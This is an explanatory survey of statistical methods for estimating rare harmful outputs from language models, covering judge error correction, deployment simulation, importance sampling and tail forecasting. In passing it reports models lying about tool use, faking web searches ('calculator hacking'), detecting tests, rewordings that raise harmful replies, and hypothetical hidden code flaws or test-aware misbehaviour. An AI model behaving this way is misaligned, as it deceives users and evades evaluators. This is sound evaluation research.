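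Medical surveys have the same problem at much higher rates. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the rate from 5.3 percent to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The standard error is that large mainly because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. Even a huge survey doesn't help if the validation study is small. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) discusses a Spanish survey of 61,075 people in which about 5 percent tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. The best estimate of the test's false-alarm rate was zero, but it could have been as high as 3.5 percent. With the paper's detection rate of 82.1 percent,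 the corrected prevalence is 6.1 percent if the false-alarm rate is zero and 1.9 percent if it is 3.5 percent.

For rare harms, it is often better to have people check the judge's flags than to adjust the number of flags using the judge's error rates. In a million outputs, the example judge would flag about 1,090, and a person who read them all would find about 90 real cases. Dividing 90 by the detection rate gives the true rate, 100 cases in a million, without using the false-alarm rate. Estimating the detection rate still requires a collection of harmful outputs that resemble the ones the judge might miss.

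The correction can also mislead when testers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared the share of correct answers a judge marked correct with the share of wrong answers it marked correct. On biology questions, the first share minus the second was 0.38 for one judge on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3, where zero means no better than guessing. In one comparison with shared error rates, the corrected result put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between the two shares for each model before trusting any corrected comparison.

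Judges also disagree, and ordinary error bars don't account for this. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models classify 141 replies to hazardous prompts, varying the temperature and the wording of the judges' instructions. Disagreement over which replies were safe made up 44 percent of the total variance, while the wording of the instructions made up 4 percent. Ordinary 95 percent intervals covered the target only 80 percent of the time. Drawing more outputs doesn't remove the error from relying on one judge, but averaging over several judges reduces it.

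### Forecasting rates before release

In June 2026 OpenAI published a large test of the single-draw design on real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
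3. Run an automated audit of the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and use its measured rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. Eleven of the 20 categories it tracked covered harmful content or sensitive conversations, and the other nine covered misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools or showing awareness of being in a test. Replaying real conversations makes a test harder for a model to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.1 percent of the simulated ones, 5.4 percent of the real ones and nearly all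 of those from conventional evaluations.

The researchers compared the forecasts with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, which covers nine of the harmful-content categories and uses real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the older test in 7. Three of the older test's six misses were on extremism, where it had found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 against 7 out of 10. But those cases show a real weakness of small test sets, which can't detect a change when both rates are too low to produce a failure.

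OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of category and model, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some categories are hundreds of times more common than others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will produce a high correlation.

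A harder test is whether the simulation beats simply assuming that the new model will behave like the last one. Williams and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance for GPT-5.4, and the simulation failed it (p = 0.66). It was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, by a measure that penalises a forecast for making the observed count improbable. A few common categories dominate that measure. These are some of the rates, per 100,000 replies:

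| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be. In the registered comparison with Challenging Prompts, the simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in the older test's estimates after seeing the outcomes and don't count the result as confirmatory. They had also revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, though before anyone on the team looked at the outcome data.

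The largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, because the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three cases in 200,000 conversations, and the exact interval for three cases reaches only 4.4 per 100,000. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removed any difference in prompts, and compared the result with its real behaviour. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was also the method's main success, because an audit of simulated conversations would have caught the behaviour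 before it first appeared, in GPT-5.1.

The rates are based on uncorrected verdicts from a GPT-5 grader. The same grader marked both the forecasts and the real traffic, so its mistakes could inflate both and the two would still agree. The rates are so low that a few mistakes would be enough. One false alarm per 20,000 replies would produce a rate of 5 per 100,000, which is higher than the measured rate for self-harm.

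Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, so the study also used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from replaying 100,000 of them were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 64 percent of the time. That is better than chance and useful for a rough outside check, but not reliable enough to decide a close comparison.

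These experiments cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts their limit at about one in 200,000 messages. The limit for discovering a new kind of misbehaviour was a higher rate, because the researchers assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new types, they calculated that 700,000 conversations could rule out only those more common than about 1 in 35,000. For a known behaviour and a perfect judge, the rule of three would give a limit of 1 in 233,000. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million would probably miss. The chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 9.5 percent. Estimating such a rate therefore requires methods that do more than count failures in a random sample.

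## Worst-case tails: estimating rare harmful outputs

Some failures are too rare to count in a random sample. A tester can estimate their rate by making them more common during the test and correcting for that afterwards, or by measuring risks that are large enough to observe and extrapolating to rarer ones. Researchers have tried both methods, for rare outputs to a single prompt and for rare prompts.

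### Measures of the worst cases

Prompt risk doesn't measure how bad the harmful outputs are. A tester who scores severity on a scale can instead report the worst of k, the highest score among k outputs for the same prompt. In an early example, RealToxicityPrompts (2020) collected sentence openings from the web and had each model continue every opening 25 times. It took the highest toxicity score for each opening and averaged these maxima over all the openings. The result depends on k, so a figure for 25 outputs isn't comparable with one for 100.

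The riskiest of n prompts from real use can have a high prompt risk even when the deployment rate is low. If one prompt in 100,000 always produces harm and the others never do, the deployment rate is 0.001 percent, but a million prompts will almost certainly include at least one with a risk of 100 percent.

Another measure is the average severity of the worst share of outputs, which people in finance call conditional value at risk. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, uses the worst tenth. In a pilot with one continuation for each of 2,000 prompts, a small Qwen model had a mean toxicity of 0.0027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mean for its worst tenth was 0.0206. That tenth accounted for about three-quarters of the sample's total toxicity. The measure is only useful with graded scores. If outputs are scored only as harmful or harmless, and fewer than a tenth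 are harmful, the mean of the worst tenth is just ten times the harm rate.

### Ten thousand replies to one request

The brute-force test by Angell and colleagues, with 10,000 draws per request, exposed rare harmful replies in all five models. These are the shares of the 313 requests that drew at least one:

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
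| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models look nearly safe when judged by greedy replies, with between one and five harmful replies each. Greedy replies also hide differences between the models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie at five, but they are ten points apart after 10,000 draws. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 draws per request, when the order reversed.

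These counts are very sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because one false alarm among 10,000 replies is enough to count a request as harmful. If a request never produces harm and the judge wrongly flags harmless replies at a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or 63 percent. At a rate of one in 100,000, it is still 9.5 percent. Angell and colleagues don't report their judge's false-alarm rate.

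The Olmo-3-7B result gives a rough limit on false alarms, though, because they affected at most 17.9 percent of requests even if every flag on that model was wrong. If Llama-3.1-8B's harmless replies were no more likely to be flagged by mistake, most of its 74 percent must be real. But they may have been more likely to be flagged, because a judge is more likely to misread a vague half-answer than a flat refusal, and some models give more half-answers than others.

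The wording of a request can matter even more than the number of draws. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to get past refusals. Some rewordings changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the riskiest rewording.

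A few thousand replies are too few to check a risk of 1 in 8 million, but high risks are easy to check by counting. For a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 replies from Llama-3.1-8B to each original wording. They found at least one harmful reply for 11 percent of the requests, compared with 61 percent when they used the riskiest rewordings. Occasional false alarms can't explain this gap, because a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 replies would flag about 1 percent of harmless prompts over 100 draws. A developer who has precisely measured the risk of one wording may therefore know little about the risk of the underlying request.

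### Importance sampling

Brute force is expensive, and 10,000 draws reveal little about risks below one in 10,000. Importance sampling needs fewer draws because they come from a riskier variant, a version of the same model that someone has altered to refuse less often. Write p(y) for the probability of output y under the original model and q(y) for its probability under the variant. The prompt risk is then

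r = Σ p(y) · h(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · h(y)

The second sum is an average over the variant's outputs. To estimate it, the tester draws k outputs from the variant, has the judge mark each one as harmful or not, adds up the weights p(y)/q(y) of the harmful ones, and divides by k. A harmful output that the variant produces 1,000 times as often as the original does counts as one-thousandth of an output. The estimate is right on average as long as the variant can produce every harmful output that the original can.

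Suppose the true risk is 1 in 10,000 and the tester can afford 500 draws. With the original model, the chance of seeing no harmful output at all is 95 percent. Now suppose a variant gives harmful outputs half the time and has made each of them 5,000 times as likely. About 250 of the 500 draws will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is

(250 × 1/5,000) / 500 = 1/10,000

The estimate's standard error is about 4.5 percent of the true risk. Matching that precision by counting failures in samples from the original model would take about 5 million draws.

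Real variants don't raise all harmful outputs by the same factor. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful output, A and B, which are equally common in the original, but the variant produces almost only A:

| | Original | Variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005% | 49.99% | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.5 |

The variant is still harmful half the time, but 95 percent of runs with 500 draws will contain no B, and their estimates will be around 0.005 percent, half the true risk. A run with a single B gives about 0.105 percent, roughly ten times the true risk. The average over many runs is correct, but a tester whose run contains no B has no warning that the estimate is too low, because all the weights are equal and the estimate looks very stable.

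Long replies make uneven weights more likely, because the weight of a reply is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens. If the two models differ by 5 percent on each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the variant close to the original. They can blend the two models' token probabilities, or have the variant begin a reply and the original finish it, so that only the opening tokens affect the weight. They choose among such settings automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

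This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 draws were enough for risks of around 1 in 10,000. However, the brute-force estimates are weak evidence when risks are this low. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 draws produce one harmful output on average, and the exact 95 percent interval for one failure runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which brute force had found no harmful outputs, where a better method is most needed.

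Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on much rarer events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They trained the variant to make a chosen event more likely and increased a penalty for straying from the original whenever the importance weights became unstable. The training needs no examples of the event, which is important when the original so rarely produces one. They tested more than 300 events, all with independently estimated reference values. For events that depended only on which tokens appear in the text and had probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as counting, including the compute used to train the variant.

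That is a large reduction, but the estimates were still rough. For events rarer than one in 10 million, with 128 draws per estimate, 95 percent of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That may be enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. The models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were chosen because their probabilities could be verified. Harmfulness is harder to turn into a training signal than the presence of a certain token.

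### Extrapolating from a riskier variant

Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the AI company Goodfire, avoid weights altogether. Their method, logit path extrapolation, uses a series of models between the original and the riskier variant. Logits are the token scores that go into softmax. At each token, the method computes both models' logits and mixes them:

mixed logits = α · original + (1 − α) · variant

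This is the original model at α = 1 and the variant at α = 0. The tester starts near the original and moves towards the variant in steps of 0.05, with ten draws at each step, until at least half of the replies are harmful. The tester then goes back towards the original with up to 100 draws per step and stops when no reply is harmful. Finally, the tester fits a straight line to the logarithm of the harm rate and extends it to α = 1.

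For example, if 10 percent of replies are harmful at α = 0.6 and 1 percent at α = 0.8, extending the line to α = 1 gives 0.1 percent, assuming the harm rate keeps falling by the same factor with each step. If the rate instead fell a hundredfold over the last step, the true rate would be 0.01 percent and the estimate would be ten times too high. Pernice and Aranguri observed a roughly straight line for harm rates below 50 percent on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, but they have no theory to explain it and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

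Their main result is that the method needs up to 30 times fewer draws than ordinary sampling to sort prompts by risk. This figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the estimated rates. They took prompts that had produced no harmful reply in 100 draws and split them into those that produced at least one in 100,000 draws and those that produced none. They then measured how often each method gave a higher estimate to a prompt from the first group than to one from the second. The split depends heavily on the judge. If it wrongly flagged an average of only one harmless reply in 100,000, it would put 63 percent of harmless prompts in the first group.

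The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling drew directly from the fully altered variant, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep weights stable. A fair comparison of both methods at their best would need that tuning.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

An evaluation with 1,000 prompts can't directly measure how risky the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will be. Jones and colleagues forecast that risk in five steps using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

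1. Draw m prompts at random from the kind of traffic the model will receive, and estimate the risk r of each.
2. Turn each risk into a score, ψ = −log(−log r), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Rank the scores. Treat the highest as a score that one prompt in m + 1 exceeds, the second highest as one that two in m + 1 exceed, and so on.
4. Plot the logarithm of these shares against the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b.
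5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and turn that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from a general result about tails. For many distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls by about the same factor each time the threshold rises by a fixed amount, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Suppose the fitted line from 1,000 prompts passes through a score of −2.3 for one prompt in 100 and −2.0 for one in 1,000. The score then rises by 0.3 each time prompts get ten times rarer:

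| One prompt in | Score | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.3 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | −1.7 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | −1.4 | 1.7% |

The first two rows are within the range of the evaluation, and the last two are forecasts. No prompt in this evaluation would look alarming, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts is forecast to include one that succeeds about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all combinations of evaluation and deployment size, 72 percent were that close. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, did worse. It made the more dangerous error,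 forecasting too low, 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the tail method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence for each substance, which takes a single pass through the model instead of thousands of sampled replies. A model can give the same information in many other words, so these tests didn't measure the overall risk of harmful outputs. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per prompt and checked them for a keyword. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50 percent.

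Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure the risk of any harmful output instead. They estimated the risk of all 7,725 rewordings of their requests, then used a random 30 percent to predict the worst cases in the other 70 percent. The predictions were good, but the test was easy because nearly every request had rewordings in both parts. It doesn't show how well the estimates predict the risk of entirely new requests.

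### When the forecasts are too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors of the extreme-value forecast come from. Apart from a remainder that is small for many kinds of tail, they find

forecast − truth = ranking noise + curvature − missing kinds of prompt

Ranking noise comes from the positions in step 3. The share of prompts that exceed the highest of m scores is 1/(m + 1) on average, but the line uses the logarithm of the share, and the average of that logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average share. The top scores are therefore typically rarer than their positions imply, so the fitted scores rise too quickly with rarity, and forecasts from the ten highest scores are too high on average. This fits the finding that only 34 percent of the original forecasts were too low.

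Curvature is the error from treating a curved tail as straight. The forecast is too high if the rise in scores slows as prompts get rarer, and too low if it speeds up.

The forecast is always too low when the evaluation is missing kinds of prompt that occur in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum give an example in which one prompt in 100 million is likely to make a chat model comply with a request it should refuse. An evaluation with a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while a deployment with 10 billion would include about a hundred. If the other prompts give no hint of this weakness, no method can predict it by extrapolating from them.

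Forecasts for real prompts have had errors of this dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050. So developers can't rely on forecasts being too high, as Jones and colleagues found they tended to be with machine-written prompts, to give them a safety margin.

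Checking the shape of the tail before trusting a straight line takes far more data than the forecast does. Zhou compared a model with a slightly disturbed copy of itself on 2,000 prompts and found a large difference, 0.28, in the tail index, which measures how quickly a tail thins out. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 scores in the tail, whereas the forecast uses ten.

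Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set, and trained the model so that the forecast from the evaluation set matched the worst cases in the deployment set. In a game where a small model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version reduced the error about threefold. But training a model on a risk score can make the score less trustworthy, for instance if the score covers only the first word of a reply and the model leaks the password later. The researchers checked longer replies from trained 4-billion-parameter models and found no leaks.

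### Searching a known set of prompts

Importance sampling also works on prompts. The tester draws risky prompts more often than they occur in real traffic and weights each failure by q(x)/g(x), where q(x) is the prompt's share of real traffic and g(x) is its share of the test. This requires q(x) for every prompt, which nobody knows for real traffic, so researchers have used artificial sets of prompts.

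Wu and Hilton did early work of this kind in 2024 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. They estimated how often very small language models, with one to four layers, would pick a particular next token after a random string of tokens. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The budget was about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activity or logits and extend it into the tail. Ordinary sampling did worse than both.

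Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (five nines means 99.999 percent accuracy), applied the idea to school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be changed. Failures clustered on a few values. On one problem template, 82 percent of the failures by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. The method first draws all values equally often, then shifts towards the values that produced failures, and repeats this ten times before making the weighted estimate. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. Most gains were far smaller, often between two- and tenfold, because they depend on how concentrated the failures are.

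Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when a majority vote among several replies was wrong. The 156-fold gain came with votes among 16 replies and almost disappeared with four. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the prompts that fail consistently. Counting failures this way makes sense for a system that votes before it answers, but it would hide the kind of harm that Angell and colleagues measured, because a harmful reply that appears once in 10,000 draws would lose almost every vote.

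*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. It generates random 40-token prompts from the vocabulary of a separate small model and estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. The tester first draws 1,000 prompts and keeps the 10% with the most severe replies. The tester then makes small random changes to those prompts to produce the next 1,000, accepting a change only if the reply is at least as severe as the cut-off for that 10%. Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by a tenth.

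For example, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, with high reasoning effort, would write at least 20,000 tokens in response to such a prompt. The successive cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000. The estimate was therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335 percent

This took 3,700 replies. Ordinary sampling would have found about one such case in that many. The method depends on a severity score that rises gradually, which both behaviours in the study, length and repetition, have. A judge that marks replies only as harmful or harmless doesn't show which harmless replies came close to being harmful.

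RareTrap's probabilities also depend heavily on the source of the artificial prompts. When the researchers generated prompts from Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B's own vocabulary, 54.5 percent of that model's replies were too long. With prompts from a small Qwen model, the share was 0.93 percent. Eshra and colleagues call their results "controlled reference measures" for comparing models on the same prompts, not estimates of how often users will encounter a failure.

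### What the estimates depend on

The methods differ in what a tester has to have:

| Method | What it estimates | Access to the model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling on outputs | risk of one prompt | token probabilities | a variant that produces every kind of harm |
| Logit path extrapolation | risk of one prompt | logits | a riskier variant and a log-linear trend |
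| Extreme-value forecast | riskiest of n prompts | replies, or token probabilities for a fixed sentence | prompts typical of real use and a straight tail |
| Importance sampling on prompts | failure rate over prompts | replies, plus the weights in ARC's version | a known probability for each prompt |
| RareTrap | share of prompts with a severe reply | replies | artificial prompts and a graded severity score |

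Outside testers can often see only a model's replies, which rules out the first two methods for most commercial models. The developer has the weights and usually some less restricted versions of the model. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that making rare harms common in a test is itself dangerous. Text on a researcher's screen may do little damage, but an agent that can delete files or send messages needs to be tested in a sealed environment.

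A variant that refuses less often is good for finding answers to requests that the model should refuse, but it may be useless for finding other failures. For example, a coding model might very occasionally insert a hidden flaw into a program. Weakening its refusals may not make this more common, and if it doesn't, a few hundred draws from the variant would give an estimate of zero. A tester can partly guard against this by using several variants made in different ways and checking whether their estimates agree.

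The extreme-value forecast also assumes that the model will receive the same kinds of prompts in deployment as in evaluation. Developers can take evaluation prompts from past traffic, as Williams and colleagues did in their simulated deployments, but attackers change their prompts once they see what fails, and new products attract new kinds of requests.

All the methods also rely on the judge's definition of failure. If a judge never flags a certain kind of harm, the estimated rate of that harm is zero however many outputs the tester draws. Correcting for the judge's known error rates doesn't help if the labelled examples used to measure those rates contain no harm of that kind.

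The probability of a failure is hardest to estimate when nobody can find what triggers it. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, a scrambled code that is practically impossible to reverse. Finding a prompt that produces one particular hash would take more computing power than anyone has, so no search could provide an example for importance sampling. Yet the probability of getting that hash is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. ARC is interested in methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activity because of cases like this, including a model that behaves well until it recognises that it is no longer in a test. Those methods can give an estimate without an example of the failure, but so far they have been less accurate than importance sampling, even on models with four layers or fewer.

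## Consistency: behaviour that changes between resamples

To measure a harm rate, a tester needs a judge who can recognise harmful outputs. But comparing a model's outputs with each other can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model tells one user that a medicine is safe during pregnancy and tells another that it isn't, at least one of them got a wrong answer.

Consistency is agreement, on the points that matter, between outputs that ought to agree. To measure it, a tester needs a rule g that picks out the relevant part of an output y, such as a verdict, a dose or the choice to refuse. There are then three things to check:

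| What the tester changes | What should hold | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (same prompt, new draw) | g(y) = g(y′) | the model approves a refund, then denies it |
| the wording of the question | g(y) = g(y′) | the model refuses, then helps after a rephrasing |
| the question itself | a logical relation between g(y) and g(y′) | the model gives rain 60 percent and no rain 60 percent |

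Consistency on a single prompt is the probability that two independent draws agree. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, a paper on medical answers, defines repeatability as agreement under identical conditions and reproducibility as agreement under changed conditions. Two wordings of a prompt can get different answers just because each reply is a random draw, so a test of the effect of wording also needs repeated draws on the same wording for comparison.

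### Which differences matter

Replies can differ in almost every sentence and still give the same advice. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that small models rarely produced the same text twice, even at a temperature of 0.2, but their replies were very close in meaning, with average similarity scores between 0.94 and 0.97. A high similarity score doesn't rule out a dangerous difference, because "take this with food" and "never take this with food" are similar sentences.

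Verdicts can change as well. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, deterministic, tested 14 commercial deployments, each a model reached through a particular service. Every deployment received the same 70 prompts five times on each of two days, at temperature zero if the service accepted that setting. Each prompt asked whether the documents for a blood glucose meter met a certain requirement. Twelve of the 14 deployments changed at least one verdict. These are the numbers of prompts, out of 70, on which five runs in one day disagreed when Suzuki used the model developers' own services:

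| Model | Verdict changed | Cited passages changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 |

One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "satisfied" once, "not satisfied" once and "cannot determine" three times. The two runs with opposite verdicts relied on different studies in the same document. An expert who saw only one of the five replies wouldn't know that the verdict varied. Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts never changed within a day, but one or two changed between days, which a one-day test would have missed.

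Agents take actions as well as writing text, so the tester has to decide when two actions count as the same. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two small open models work on 50 tasks that can involve writing orders in a patient's record. They ran every task five times at each of two temperatures, with identical inputs. In comparing the clinical content of the orders, they ignored timestamps and workflow status but counted any difference in codes, recorded values or doses.

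At temperature 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B wrote an order in at least one run on 43 of the tasks. The clinical content differed between runs on 28 of them, and on 26 the model wrote an order in some runs but not in others. On 22 of the 43, all five runs failed the benchmark even though the orders differed, so a tester who looked only at pass or fail would have seen perfect consistency on those tasks. Both models were small and compressed, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current agents.

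### Grouping outputs by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers disagree in meaning, whatever their wording. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) gives the steps:

1. Draw several outputs for one prompt.
2. Put two outputs in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. A language model usually decides this.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups from their shares p₁, p₂ and so on: H = −Σ p_c · log p_c.

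If ten outputs fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the entropy is

−(0.5 · log 0.5 + 0.3 · log 0.3 + 0.2 · log 0.2) = 1.03 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The entropy would be zero if all ten outputs meant the same thing, and 2.30 nats if they all meant different things.

Long replies are hard to group by mutual entailment, because if one reply contains an extra detail, the other no longer entails it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) instead checks one claim at a time. It samples 25 replies, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy across those three groups.

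If only one meaning can be right, at least half of the outputs in the 5–3–2 example are wrong. More generally, the error rate among the outputs is at least 1 minus the share of the largest group. But the largest group can also be wrong, even when entropy is low. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adds that semantic entropy alone is an unreliable sign of error, because small changes to a model can shift the probabilities used to calculate it.

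Entropy estimated from ten draws tends to be too low, because rare answers often don't appear among them. The share of pairs that disagree doesn't have this bias, and in the example it is 31 of 45 pairs, or 69 percent. Bellibatlu and colleagues report this share because the chance of seeing at least one difference rises with every extra run, so that chance can't be compared between a study with five runs and one with three.

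### Succeeding every time

When each attempt either succeeds or fails, two measures describe what happens over k attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one does. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

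An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has only a 43 percent chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts, but it is almost certain to succeed at least once. If a program can check the answers, as it often can for code, the user can discard the failures, so the natural measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The chance that every attempt succeeds matters more when a failure affects someone directly, such as when an agent wrongly cancels a customer's booking.

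To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, a tester divides the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, the estimate is 9/45, or 20 percent. Raising the observed 90 percent success rate to the eighth power would give 43 percent, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

Average pass^k also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that it is never lower than the average success rate to the power k, and that it is higher when success rates vary between tasks. An agent that always solves 90 percent of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 90 percent, compared with 43 percent if it had a 90 percent chance of solving each task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the original τ-bench retail test, in which GPT-4o succeeded 61 percent of the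 time on one attempt and 25 percent of the time on all eight. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been only 2 percent.

Two 2026 tests illustrate how different agents can be:

| Agent | Tasks | Runs per task | Solved every time | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, using a computer | 50 | 5 | 42 (84%) | 44 (88%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on planning and optimization problems | 107 | 3 | 14 (13%) | 47 (44%) |

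The Astra figures come from *cua-speedrun* (2026) and the DeepSeek figures from *ORAgentBench* (2026). The tasks are different, so the table doesn't rank the two models, but it does suggest different remedies. Astra failed all five attempts at six tasks, so retrying those would help little. DeepSeek's agent solved 33 tasks in some runs but not others, so a way to pick out its good attempts would help a lot.

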